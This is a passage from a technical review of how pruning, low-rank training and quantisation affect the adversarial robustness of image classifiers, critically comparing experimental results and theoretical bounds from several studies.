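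Both LeNet-300-100 results could be accurate, because the two attacks use different norms. Suppose the score gap is equally sensitive to $k$ pixels and insensitive to the rest. In the linear case, the $\ell_\infty$ margin is then the $\ell_2$ margin divided by $\sqrt{k}$. If pruning halves $k$ and shrinks the $\ell_2$ margin by 20%, the $\ell_\infty$ margin grows by 13%. Alternatively, FGSM may have missed more adversarial examples on the sparse network because it takes only one step. An iterative $\ell_\infty$ attack such as PGD could have helped distinguish these explanations, but Guo and colleagues did not report one.

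### Removing filters and layers

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, removed whole filters, whole layers or both from networks trained on CIFAR-10. They pruned once, taking out 10% of the filters in ResNet56, for example, and retrained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. The retraining images were ordinary ones with random crops and flips. They then attacked each network with FGSM at 8/255. The table gives the change from the dense network in percentage points:

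| Network | Removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | Filters | +3.68 | +0.60 |
| ResNet56 | Layers | +3.20 | +0.84 |
| ResNet56 | Both | +0.36 | −0.60 |
| MobileNetV2 | Filters | +0.64 | +0.37 |
| MobileNetV2 | Layers | +1.44 | +0.15 |
| MobileNetV2 | Both | +1.05 | +0.17 |
| VGG16 | Filters | −2.21 | +0.89 |

The gain in ResNet56 did not depend on the criterion used to choose filters, since four other criteria gave gains of 3.00 to 4.29 points. But the gain was small in absolute terms, with accuracy under FGSM rising from 21.6% to 25.3%, so the pruned network still misclassified about three-quarters of the attacked images.

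Jordao and Pedrini conclude that pruning improves robustness in general, partly because the average change was positive for every network. VGG16's average change was +0.63 points, but this includes the gain on clean images and a gain of 4.86 points on images with the centre blanked out. The latter is weak evidence about the input margin, because blanking out the centre doesn't search for the most damaging change. VGG16 got worse under FGSM, the only attack they used that exploits the network's gradients.

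FGSM is also unreliable for measuring gains this small. The ten-point gap between FGSM and twenty-step PGD on Mądry and colleagues' network is more than twice the largest gain here, so the gains could appear just because FGSM worked slightly less well after pruning.

In one experiment, Jordao and Pedrini did separate removal from retraining. They removed one filter at a time and left all the other weights unchanged. For 8% of the filters, removal improved accuracy under FGSM with no loss of clean accuracy. That share rose to 80% when they allowed a loss of up to one point. Removal alone can therefore raise accuracy under FGSM, but the figures include improvements as small as one more correctly classified image, so they don't show that the effect is large enough to matter. When they removed whole layers instead, accuracy under FGSM never improved without a loss of clean accuracy, and it improved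 for fewer than 20% of layers with a loss of up to one point.

### Tests with stronger attacks

Pavlitska and colleagues point out that neither of these two favourable studies reported results for PGD. In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) ran PGD with forty steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and an attack that changes as few pixels as possible. They computed every attack on the pruned network being tested, so the attacker had full knowledge of it.

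They tried nine pruning methods. Each removed single weights, small blocks of weights called kernels, or whole filters, and chose them by magnitude within each layer, by magnitude across the network, or at random. Each round removed half of what remained, and they retrained the network to convergence before the next round. The following results are for ResNet18 on Imagenette, a dataset with ten classes, after removing the smallest single weights across the whole network. They are averages over five runs:

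| Sparsity | Clean accuracy | PGD, limit 1/255 | Carlini–Wagner, $\ell_2$ limit 20 | 120 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.6% | 34.8% | 34.5% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 37.7% | 34.3% | 37.2% |
| 75% | 86.6% | 34.7% | 32.7% | 33.2% |
| 87.5% | 86.8% | 25.8% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| 93.75% | 86.0% | 15.8% | 23.6% | 13.4% |

At 50% sparsity, accuracy under PGD is three points higher than for the dense network. Merkle and colleagues attacked only 256 images for this network, so three points amount to about eight images, and they don't report how much the results vary between runs. The loss at 93.75% sparsity is far larger than this gain. Accuracy under PGD falls to less than half that of the dense network, although clean accuracy is still slightly higher. Guo and colleagues' warning about over-pruning therefore holds for a larger network and a stronger attack.

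Even at high compression, at least one pruning method left the network more robust to the Carlini–Wagner attack than the dense original, and filter pruning consistently did better than the other kinds. Merkle and colleagues call this intriguing and leave the explanation to further research. Choosing the best of several methods after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit, but that would not explain filter pruning's consistent lead. Merkle and colleagues also assumed that gradient masking is not a problem in pruned networks and ran no gradient-free attack to check.

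O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, found that pruning had no consistent effect on robustness. They pruned individual weights from four CIFAR-10 networks in one step, kept between a half and a thirty-second of the weights, and retrained for 40 epochs. They attacked each pruned network with ten-step PGD at 8/255. ResNet20 became slightly more robust as sparsity rose, while the robustness of VGG, GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2 rose and fell without a pattern. No pruning method made a network robust enough to count as a defence.

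Differences in architecture may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Jordao and Pedrini also saw their clearest gains in a ResNet and a loss in a VGG network. However, higher robustness tended to come with lower clean accuracy in O'Brien Weiss and colleagues' ResNet20, but not when Jordao and Pedrini removed only filters or only layers from ResNet56. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues also attacked training images rather than test images, so their measured accuracies may be too high, since networks usually fit training images better.

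They then rounded the weights of every network to 8 bits without further training. This made almost no difference, except that accuracy under attack rose slightly in most cases. The attack on each rounded network used gradients from its full-precision version, so the increase may only mean that the attack was slightly weaker.

Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, concluded that pruned networks are about as robust as the dense networks they came from. They removed 10% to 50% of the filters, retraining after each step, and tested the networks with seven attacks. But they computed the adversarial examples on the dense network and reused them on its pruned versions, so they tested whether attacks transfer. An attacker with access to the pruned network could fool it more often.

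Most accuracies in their test were also too low to reveal much. Dense ResNet50 classified 7.8% of images correctly under PGD, and its versions with filters pruned by $\ell_2$ norm classified between 7.1% and 8.3% correctly. The exception came with a different criterion for choosing filters. Removing 10% of MobileNet's filters this way raised its accuracy under PGD from 7.4% to 18.3%, but removing 20% lowered it to 4.6%. DenseNet121 followed the same pattern. If sparsity itself made these networks more robust, the gain should not vanish when another 10% of the filters are removed.

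Other papers say that pruning harms robustness. *Deadwooding* (Kaur, Fioretto and Salekin, 2022), which presents a robust pruning method, states that pruned models are often far more vulnerable than their originals. It cites Guo and colleagues, who found this only at very high sparsity. To illustrate the argument that robustness needs capacity, it also includes a drawing in which a pruned network has a simpler boundary that passes closer to some of the data, but the drawing isn't experimental evidence.

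Pavlitska and colleagues describe an unpublished 2018 study by Luyu Wang and colleagues in which pruned networks kept roughly the clean accuracy of the dense ones but did worse under FGSM, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found. Both the pruned and the dense networks failed under PGD. Pavlitska and colleagues say the study remained unpublished because its experimental evidence was too weak.

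### The effect of extra training

The main results of the five studies above, from Guo and colleagues to Vora and colleagues, compare the pruned networks with the dense network before pruning. They don't include a dense network retrained for as long as the pruned ones.

Vora and colleagues' results suggest that extra training can substantially raise clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their dense ResNet50 reached 78.1% and one of its pruned versions reached 83.1%. For MobileNet the figures were 79.2% and 84.4%. Vora and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the retraining. Their dense networks probably still had room to improve with more training, since Guo and colleagues' dense networks reached about 93% on CIFAR-10.

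This is less of a concern for Guo and colleagues' MNIST experiments, because they trained the dense networks until the training loss stopped falling. The decision boundary might still move with further training.

In a related test, Jordao and Pedrini gave the pruned ResNet56 new random weights and trained it from scratch. By their description, the network gained 3.64 points under FGSM when they trained it for as many epochs as the dense network, and 1.64 points when they doubled the epochs. The usual pruning and retraining gained 3.68 points. On these figures, the smaller architecture would account for almost the whole gain without any extra training.

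The two from-scratch figures may be swapped, however. Jordao and Pedrini call the equal-epoch run "Scratch-B" and the longer run "Scratch-E", but Liu and colleagues, whose setup they follow, use E for equal epochs and B for an equal computing budget, which can mean more epochs. If Jordao and Pedrini mixed up the labels in their description, equal training gave a gain of 1.64 points and double training 3.64, so more than half of the larger gain came from training longer. They also report no spread between runs, so chance may explain some of the difference.

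Extra training is a less likely explanation for the losses at high sparsity. Merkle and colleagues' sparsest networks were retrained the most but were the least robust to PGD, so extra training could explain this only if it made networks less robust.

Retraining on adversarial examples is a different intervention. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning on Compressed Neural Networks* (2024) reports that it can make compressed networks much more robust, but this does not show that compression helped.

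### Noise and image corruptions

How much of a network is safe to prune also depends on the images used to test it. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, defined a network's prune potential as the highest sparsity at which its accuracy stays within half a percentage point of the dense network's. They pruned in rounds and repeated the full training schedule after each one. The table gives the prune potential for networks pruned by weight magnitude, first on ordinary test images and then averaged over corruptions such as blur, fog and noise:

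| Network | Dataset | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 85.8% | 63.6% |

VGG16 and WRN16-8, a wider residual network, look equally easy to prune on ordinary images, but VGG16 loses much more of its prune potential on corrupted ones. As Liebenwein and colleagues added stronger random noise to the images, ResNet20's prune potential dropped to zero. Including some types of corruption in the training and retraining images restored much of the lost potential on other types.

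These experiments show that a pruned network can match the original's accuracy on clean images and still behave differently on altered ones. They don't measure the input margin.

Liebenwein and colleagues also tested whether pruning moves the decision boundary. They added random noise to test images and compared the networks' predicted classes. Pruned networks agreed with their dense original more often than a separately trained dense network did, although agreement fell as sparsity rose. They infer that the boundary stays close to where it was. If so, a large increase in margins would be surprising, but tests with random noise could easily miss a shift in the few directions that an attacker would use.

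### The experiments compared

In this table, only Merkle and colleagues and O'Brien Weiss and colleagues used PGD on the pruned network itself. None of the studies used the full AutoAttack suite.

| Study | Pruning | Retraining | Attack | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2018 | Single weights, in rounds | After every round | FGSM and a randomised variant; DeepFool; Carlini–Wagner | Rises at moderate sparsity, then falls |
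| Jordao and Pedrini, 2021 | Filters, layers or both, mainly in one round | 200 epochs | FGSM at 8/255 | Rises in ResNet56, rises slightly in MobileNetV2, falls in VGG16 |
| Merkle and colleagues, 2021 | Weights, kernels or filters, in rounds | To convergence after every round | Forty-step PGD; Carlini–Wagner; few-pixel attack | Little change or a small rise at moderate sparsity; large fall under PGD at high sparsity; some gains for filter pruning under Carlini–Wagner |
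| O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2022 | Single weights, in one step | 40 epochs | Ten-step PGD at 8/255, on training images | No consistent direction |
| Vora and colleagues, 2023 | Filters, in rounds | After every round | Seven attacks, all computed on the dense network | Mostly unchanged |
| Liebenwein and colleagues, 2021 | Weights or filters, in rounds | Full schedule after every round | None; random noise and image corruptions | Falls at sparsities that preserve clean accuracy |

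## How compression can create sensitive directions

Robustness often falls at sparsities where clean accuracy is still high. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues propose that this happens because a layer that is easy to compress has most of its weight in a few neurons or directions, which an attacker can target.

A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. Its singular values are the stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the spectral norm. The 4-by-4 identity matrix has four singular values of 1. A matrix of the same size with a single entry of 2 and zeros elsewhere has one singular value of 2 and three of 0. The squared singular values of each matrix add up to 4, so both have a Frobenius norm of 2. But the second matrix can double a change to its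 input, which the identity would leave the same size. The second matrix is also much easier to compress, because only one of its singular values is nonzero.

For $\ell_\infty$ changes, the largest amplification is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, since an attacker can change every input at once. Four matrices with the same Frobenius norm of 2 compare as follows:

| 4-by-4 matrix | Largest $\ell_2$ amplification | Largest $\ell_\infty$ amplification |
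|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 1 |
| ½ in every entry | 2 | 2 |
| One entry of 2, the rest zero | 2 | 2 |
| One row of 1s, the rest zero | 2 | 4 |

### The bounds for one layer

To measure how compressible an $m$-by-$m$ matrix is, Barsbey and colleagues keep its $k$ largest singular values. The error $\epsilon$ is the share of the sum of all singular values that this leaves out. The spread $\beta$ compares the values that remain: the smallest of them is $1-\beta$ times the largest. The spectral norm then satisfies

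$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt m}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F.$$

The Frobenius norm measures the total weight, and the two fractions measure how unevenly the matrix distributes it. The bound rises when fewer singular values dominate, or when one of the dominant values is much larger than the others. The bound is exactly 1 for the identity with $k=4$, and 4 for the matrix with one entry of 2. The second bound is twice the true spectral norm and also exceeds the Frobenius norm, which is itself always an upper bound on the spectral norm.

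A lower bound in the paper's appendix is better evidence that the norm itself rises:

$$\|W\|_2 \ge \sqrt{\frac{1-m\epsilon^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F.$$

When $\epsilon$ is zero, this is the Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt k$, which gives the correct values of 1 and 2 for the two matrices. It is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/\sqrt m$, or 5% for a layer with 400 neurons, so it applies only to very compressible layers.

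Neuron compressibility uses the rows of the matrix, each of which holds one neuron's incoming weights. Suppose that $k_\nu$ rows dominate, with error $\epsilon_\nu$ and spread $\beta_\nu$ measured on the rows' sums of absolute values. Suppose also that within each row, keeping the $k_r$ largest entries leaves out a share $\epsilon_r$ of the row's Euclidean length. Then

$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\epsilon_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{m k_r}+m\epsilon_r}{k_\nu}\cdot\|W\|_F,$$

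where $\|W\|_\infty$ is the largest $\ell_\infty$ amplification. Concentrating the weight in fewer rows raises this bound, but concentrating it in fewer entries within each row lowers it. The table shows both effects. Gathering the weight from a matrix full of ½s into one row raises the $\ell_\infty$ amplification from 2 to 4, and gathering that row into one entry brings it back to 2.

### From one layer to a network

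The product of the layers' norms is a pessimistic bound for the whole network, because it assumes that each layer passes its most amplified direction to the most sensitive direction of the next. Barsbey and colleagues correct for this with alignment terms. For the part of a ReLU network before its final linear classifier, with $h$ hidden layers of equal compressibility, the $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant satisfies

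$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{h}\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt m}{k}\cdot\|W_j\|_F\right)\prod_{j=1}^{h-1}A(j).$$

The term $A(j)$ measures how strongly the dominant output directions of layer $j$ feed the dominant input directions of layer $j+1$, for the worst possible pattern of active neurons. It also includes a remainder that vanishes as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. $A(j)$ is close to 1 if the directions line up and close to 0 if they are perpendicular, in which case the amplified change has little effect on the next layer. The $\ell_\infty$ bound has the same form, except that each layer may appear in only one alignment term, so the pairs of layers are chosen to give the tightest bound.

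For a two-class network, the bound also limits how much an attack can raise the average loss. Barsbey and colleagues tested this on small networks of different ranks that distinguished the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The predicted and measured increases had a correlation of 0.947, but the predictions were about ten times too large, so the bound ranked these networks well but gave no useful guarantee. These results don't measure the input margin, because the increase in loss depends on the scale of the networks' scores.

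### Networks trained to be compressible

The experiments made networks compressible during training in three main ways. A penalty on the sum of a layer's singular values encourages the layer to rely on few directions. Group lasso, a penalty on the lengths of the rows, pushes whole neurons towards zero. Low-rank factorisation builds each layer from thin matrices, which limits the number of directions it can use.

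All three can also change the total weight. To separate the effects, Barsbey and colleagues rescaled the layers of their fully connected networks to a fixed Frobenius norm at every training step. For ResNet18, they used ordinary weight decay and a scale-invariant version of group lasso. They mostly attacked unpruned networks, using AutoPGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack.

Robust accuracy fell as compressibility rose in fully connected networks and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, VGG16 on CIFAR-100, and a wide ResNet on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. For ResNet18, it also fell under FGSM, Square Attack and the full AutoAttack suite. In ResNet18 and the wide ResNet, robust accuracy rose slightly under a mild neuron penalty before it fell.

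The exact numbers are available for two pretrained image transformers, ViT and Swin, that Barsbey and colleagues retrained with a group lasso penalty, ViT on CIFAR-10 and Swin on SVHN. The attack limit was 2/255, a quarter of the usual one:

| Penalty strength | ViT clean | ViT robust | Swin clean | Swin robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
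| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The clearest evidence comes from Swin, which at the strongest penalty loses 30 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy. ViT also loses nine points of clean accuracy, so part of its decline in robust accuracy may reflect a worse classifier. At penalty strengths up to 0.005, robust accuracy falls by less than three points in both networks.

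Other tests support the proposed mechanism. Barsbey and colleagues trained two networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, one of them with a strong penalty on its singular values to make it compressible, and compared attacks on the two using 100 images. The attacks on the ordinary network used all of its 20 strongest directions, while those on the compressible network concentrated on a few. On one image, PGD converged on the strongest direction within six steps. NES, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network with random changes to the input, also found the sensitive directions after about 200 steps. Because NES doesn't use the network's own gradients, misleading gradients are unlikely to explain the result.

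If a few directions are sensitive for every image, a single change, called a universal perturbation, should fool the network on many images. Barsbey and colleagues compared increasing a network's row compressibility at a fixed Frobenius norm with increasing its Frobenius norm without the penalty. Both made the network more vulnerable to ordinary attacks, but only the increase in compressibility also made it more vulnerable to universal perturbations. When they trained ResNet18 against universal perturbations instead of ordinary adversarial examples, the spread among its dominant filters fell sharply.

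The weakness also carried over to a new task. ResNet18 networks were trained on CIFAR-100 with increasing penalties, then frozen except for the final layer, which was replaced with a new one trained on CIFAR-10. Networks whose frozen layers were more compressible were less robust on the new task. Adversarial training, with altered images making up half of each batch, raised robust accuracy overall but left its decline with compressibility almost unchanged.

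### Compressibility and the removal of weights

These networks still had all their weights, so the results show the harm from training towards compressibility and don't measure the effect of pruning. Deleting whole rows cannot raise a layer's spectral norm or its $\ell_\infty$ amplification, because removing output coordinates can't increase the output's norm. Removing the smallest singular values leaves the spectral norm unchanged.

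Deleting single entries can raise a layer's spectral norm, as in the earlier two-by-two example, but not its $\ell_\infty$ amplification, because each deletion only removes a term from a row's sum of absolute values.

Compression can make a network more sensitive overall even when no layer's norm rises. Suppose two hidden neurons both copy the same pixel, and the next layer adds one and subtracts 0.9 times the other. Together they pass on a tenth of any change to that pixel. Pruning the subtracted neuron lets the whole change through. The margin can then shrink if the score depends mainly on other pixels.

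Retraining after pruning can concentrate a weight matrix's norm in fewer directions, making the layer more sensitive along them. For example, deleting two rows of the 4×4 identity matrix leaves its spectral norm at 1 and lowers its Frobenius norm from 2 to 1.41. If retraining then enlarges the two surviving entries equally until the Frobenius norm returns to 2, the spectral norm rises to 1.41. Such growth is plausible because weight norms tend to keep growing during ordinary training.

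In one test, Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, pruned its filters and then retrained it. As more filters were pruned, robust accuracy after retraining fell much faster than clean accuracy. The same pattern appeared with adversarial retraining, which matters because ordinary retraining might erode an adversarially trained network's robustness even without pruning.

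They also pruned a regularised ResNet18 and an ordinary one, both adversarially trained. The regularised network did not match the unpruned ordinary one in clean or robust accuracy at any pruning level. Under heavier pruning, however, the ordinary network lost much more accuracy, and the regularised one did considerably better on both measures. Training for compressibility may therefore still be the better choice when many filters must be removed.

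### Low-rank layers and condition numbers

Low-rank training replaces a large weight matrix with a product $USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are tall and thin and $S$ is small. Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, argue that the singular values of such layers grow very large to make up for the missing parameters. They use the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, to describe the problem.

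Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025) give an example from one layer of VGG16 in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*. With ordinary training, the layer's singular values ranged from 0.94 to 1.86, a condition number of 1.97. With low-rank training, they ranged from 0.82 to 2.78, a condition number of 3.38. Under an $\ell_2$ version of FGSM, the ordinary network had 55.0% accuracy and the low-rank network 43.4%. They caution that the difference may be smaller in other layers and architectures.

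Savostianova and colleagues measured the loss on VGG16 and CIFAR-10 under FGSM with a limit of 0.006, about 1.5/255. The two-factor method trains a plain product of two thin matrices, and CondLR, their own method, keeps the singular values close together. The CondLR results are for a condition number of at most 1.1:

| Training | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
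| Ordinary | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Two-factor | 50% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| Two-factor | 80% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| CondLR | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| CondLR | 80% | 90.6% | 37.6% |

The same experiment gives reasons to doubt that the condition number explains robustness. Two methods that kept every layer at full size and its condition number at exactly 1 reached 45.1% and 41.2% accuracy under FGSM, both below ordinary training. CondLR with a condition number of exactly 1 reached only 41.6% at 50% compression. Some of these differences may also come from how well FGSM worked on each network.

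Savostianova and colleagues bound a network's relative sensitivity, the percentage change in its output for each percentage change in its input, by the product of its condition numbers. This bound can fail for low-rank layers. For example, a layer that keeps the first of two inputs and discards the second has a condition number of 1. Changing the input from $(0.01, 1)$ to $(0.02, 1)$ is a change of about 1%, but it doubles the output. The bound requires the input to lie in the directions that the layer keeps.

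Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, apply a similar argument to pruning. In their account, moderate sparsity helps by lowering the Lipschitz constant, while excessive sparsity leaves rows or columns empty and makes the matrix ill-conditioned, meaning that its condition number is very large. Their theorem states that

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{\|W\|} \le \kappa(W),$$

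where $L$ is the local Lipschitz constant of a score difference and $\kappa(W)$ the condition number. They conclude that $\kappa$ must grow as sparsity shrinks $\|W\|$. This doesn't follow for the linear map in their proof, because $L$ is at most $2\|W\|$ and shrinks along with it. The left side therefore never exceeds 1, and no condition number is below 1 anyway.

Their definition also counts singular values of zero, so deleting one row of the identity matrix makes the condition number infinite. Under the definition of Savostianova and colleagues, it stays at 1. The layer's largest amplification is 1 before and after the deletion.

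Sinha, Singh and Krishnamurthy (2018) showed in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space* that a very small singular value causes a different kind of error. They made large changes to MNIST images along directions that had little effect on a layer's output. With a penalty on the condition number, the network labelled the changed images with much less confidence. Adversarial examples are the reverse case, in which small changes have large effects, and they depend on the largest singular values.

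Feng and colleagues provide stronger evidence in their experiments than in their theorem. They adversarially trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without an added penalty that acts on the Frobenius norm of each layer. The penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.9% to 54.1% at 90% sparsity and from 45.6% to 53.5% at 95%. These gains show that controlling the size of the weights helps very sparse networks, but not that better conditioning is the reason, because halving every entry of a matrix halves its Frobenius norm without changing its condition number.

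Their evidence for a benefit from moderate sparsity is weaker. They report that accuracy under PGD rose from 68.7% with no pruning to 72.8% at 90% sparsity, but their main comparison gives only 57.6% for the same architecture and sparsity. That comparison used a different adversarial training method, which may not explain such a large gap. Networks pruned with the two competing methods became less robust as sparsity rose.

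Low-rank compression doesn't always reduce robustness. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that it tends to make large language models more robust to adversarial inputs.

### Whether this contradicts the sparsity theorem

The theorem of Guo and colleagues keeps the surviving weights fixed, so random pruning reduces a layer's total weight. Barsbey and colleagues instead keep the total fixed and change its distribution, so both results can be true. In their layer bound, pruning lowers the Frobenius norm but can raise the factor that describes how concentrated the weights are. When two rows of an identity matrix are removed, these effects cancel and the spectral norm stays at 1. It would rise only if the remaining weights grew.

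The two accounts also agree about sparsity within rows. Barsbey and colleagues added a penalty that pushes individual weights towards zero. It could offset the harm from row compressibility under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but it did not offset the harm from spectral compressibility under $\ell_2$ attacks. Similarly, in the four matrices at the start, gathering a row of 1s into one entry halves the $\ell_\infty$ amplification but leaves the $\ell_2$ amplification at 2.

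The effect on the norms therefore matters more than the number of zeros. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives a similar condition for a linear layer that precedes a classifier. A constraint tightens the bound on worst-case sensitivity if it lowers the layer's spectral norm or the lengths of its columns.

Neither theory covers the gap between the scores, which also determines the input margin. Concentration doesn't explain all the pruning results either. In Merkle and colleagues' experiments, filter pruning consistently did better than other kinds of pruning under the Carlini–Wagner attack, even though it leaves the weight in fewer neurons.

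### Ways to spread the weight

CondLR limits concentration directly. After each update of the small matrix $S$, it computes the singular values and their root mean square, and moves any value outside a narrow band around that number to the edge of the band. Schotthöfer and colleagues use a penalty instead,

$$R(S)=\left\|S^\top S-\frac{\|S\|_F^2}{r}\,I\right\|_F,$$

where $r$ is the rank and $I$ the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when all the singular values are equal, and it works even when training adjusts the rank. On a VGG16 with about 95% of its parameters removed, it raised accuracy under the $\ell_2$ version of FGSM from 72.4% to 78.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly as well.

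For a given rank $r$ and Frobenius norm, the spectral norm is smallest when the singular values are equal, at $\|S\|_F/\sqrt r$. Both methods therefore also reduce the concentration that Barsbey and colleagues describe, and this reduction may explain the methods' benefits better than the condition number does. They cannot remove the concentration entirely, because lowering the rank raises the minimum spectral norm for a given Frobenius norm.

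Barsbey and colleagues tried three remedies. The first allows the same error $\epsilon$ in every layer, rather than removing the same share of filters from each, so layers that are harder to compress keep more filters. The second penalises differences in size among the largest 5% of filters, which lowers the spread $\beta$. Together these two preserved more clean and robust accuracy under pruning. The third, a penalty on the alignment between consecutive layers, also made compressible networks more robust.

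Some existing methods seem to control operator norms without aiming to. Barsbey and colleagues found lower $\ell_\infty$ operator norms in networks pruned with HARP and grouped kernel pruning, two structured methods designed to preserve robustness, than in networks pruned by simpler methods. Grouped kernel pruning involves no adversarial training, so adversarial training can't be the only cause of the lower norms.

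They doubt that any of these remedies can fully remove the danger of concentrating weight in a few neurons or directions. They recommend combining moderate pruning or rank reduction with other forms of compression, such as quantisation, although their theory doesn't cover quantised networks.

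## Quantised activations: when rounding removes a perturbation and when it enlarges it

Rounding can remove small changes to a number, so it looks like a direct defence against adversarial examples. The simplest version rounds the input image. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) reduced the colour depth of images before passing them to an unmodified network. To keep $i$ bits per colour channel, they rounded each pixel value to the nearest of $2^i$ evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1.

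On CIFAR-10, rounding to 4 bits raised the average accuracy under eleven attacks from 2.3% to 44.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.1%. The gain varied greatly between attacks. Accuracy rose from 2% to 72% under DeepFool and from 0% to 84% under the Carlini–Wagner $\ell_2$ attack, but only from 15% to 21% under FGSM, whose perturbations were about three times as large.

These attackers didn't know about the rounding and computed their adversarial examples on the network without it. The results therefore show that rounding undoes many existing examples, but not that it makes new ones harder to find. Xu and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit 1-bit rounding. An image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51 looks uniformly grey, but rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture. They therefore advise against relying on colour reduction alone as a defence, and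 propose using it to detect attacks by comparing the network's predictions with and without it.

Rounding the image can still force an informed attacker to make larger changes. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), an attack that accounted for 1-bit rounding succeeded on every MNIST image it tried, but its average $\ell_2$ distortion rose from 1.38 to 3.86. MNIST suits this defence because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, far from the rounding threshold at 0.5. Flipping such a pixel takes a change of about 0.5, so a distortion of 3.86 is enough to flip about 60 of the 784 pixels. Photographs have many pixels close to a threshold. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) concludes that pixel rounding is unlikely to work beyond the simplest datasets.

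### Rounding inside the network

The same thresholds appear when a network rounds its activations. Suppose activations lie between 0 and 6 and are stored in 3 bits, which gives eight levels about 0.857 apart. The first threshold is halfway between the first two levels, at about 0.43. If an attacker raises an activation from 0.10 to 0.30, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it from 0.42 to 0.44, the rounded value jumps from 0 to 0.857, which makes the change about 43 times larger.

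These two effects can cancel on average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to lie anywhere between two levels that are a step $s$ apart, and an attacker raises it by a smaller amount $d$. The activation crosses the rounding threshold with probability $d/s$, and if it does, the rounded value changes by $s$. The average change is still $d$, but the mean squared change rises from $d^2$ to $ds$. For a change of 0.2 in the 3-bit example, the probability of crossing is 23%, and the root mean square change rises from 0.20 to 0.41. *In-Distribution Consistency Regularization Improves the Generalization of Quantization-Aware Training* (2024) similarly describes quantisation as a "variance amplifier" in tests with random noise on the input.

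Rounding therefore shortens a perturbation only if activations tend to lie away from the thresholds. They often do in networks that use ReLU6, an activation function that replaces negative values with 0 and values above 6 with 6, because many activations are then at or near zero. Rounding removes small changes to these activations, but larger changes push some activations past the threshold at 0.43, and rounding then turns each of those changes into a full step.

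Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured where the benefit ends. They made adversarial versions of 128 CIFAR-10 images, with limits from 1 to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and recorded the activations $A$ after the first convolutional layer of a wide ResNet. They then computed the relative distance between the clean and the altered activations,

$$D = \frac{\|A - A_{\text{adv}}\|_2}{\|A\|_2},$$

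with and without 3-bit rounding. Rounding reduced the distance for limits up to about 3 and increased it for larger ones. The usual limit of 8 is well above this, even in the first layer.

### How perturbations grow with depth

A perturbation is harder to remove in later layers, because earlier ones may have enlarged it. If each of 16 layers lengthened it by 20%, it would end up about 18 times as long. In a VGG-16 network, Lin and colleagues found that the relative distance between clean and perturbed activations grew from layer to layer, and grew more when the activations had fewer bits. They call this the error amplification effect and blame it for the poor robustness of quantised networks.

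Rounding also adds errors of its own. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) bounds their combined effect by following each layer's rounding error through the layers after it. If rounding changes the output of layer $\ell$ by at most $e_\ell$, and layer $j$ has Lipschitz constant $L_j$, the final scores change by at most

$$E = \sum_{\ell} e_\ell \prod_{j>\ell} L_j .$$

For ten layers with an error of 0.1 each, $E$ is 1 if every Lipschitz constant is 1, and about 102 if every constant is 2.

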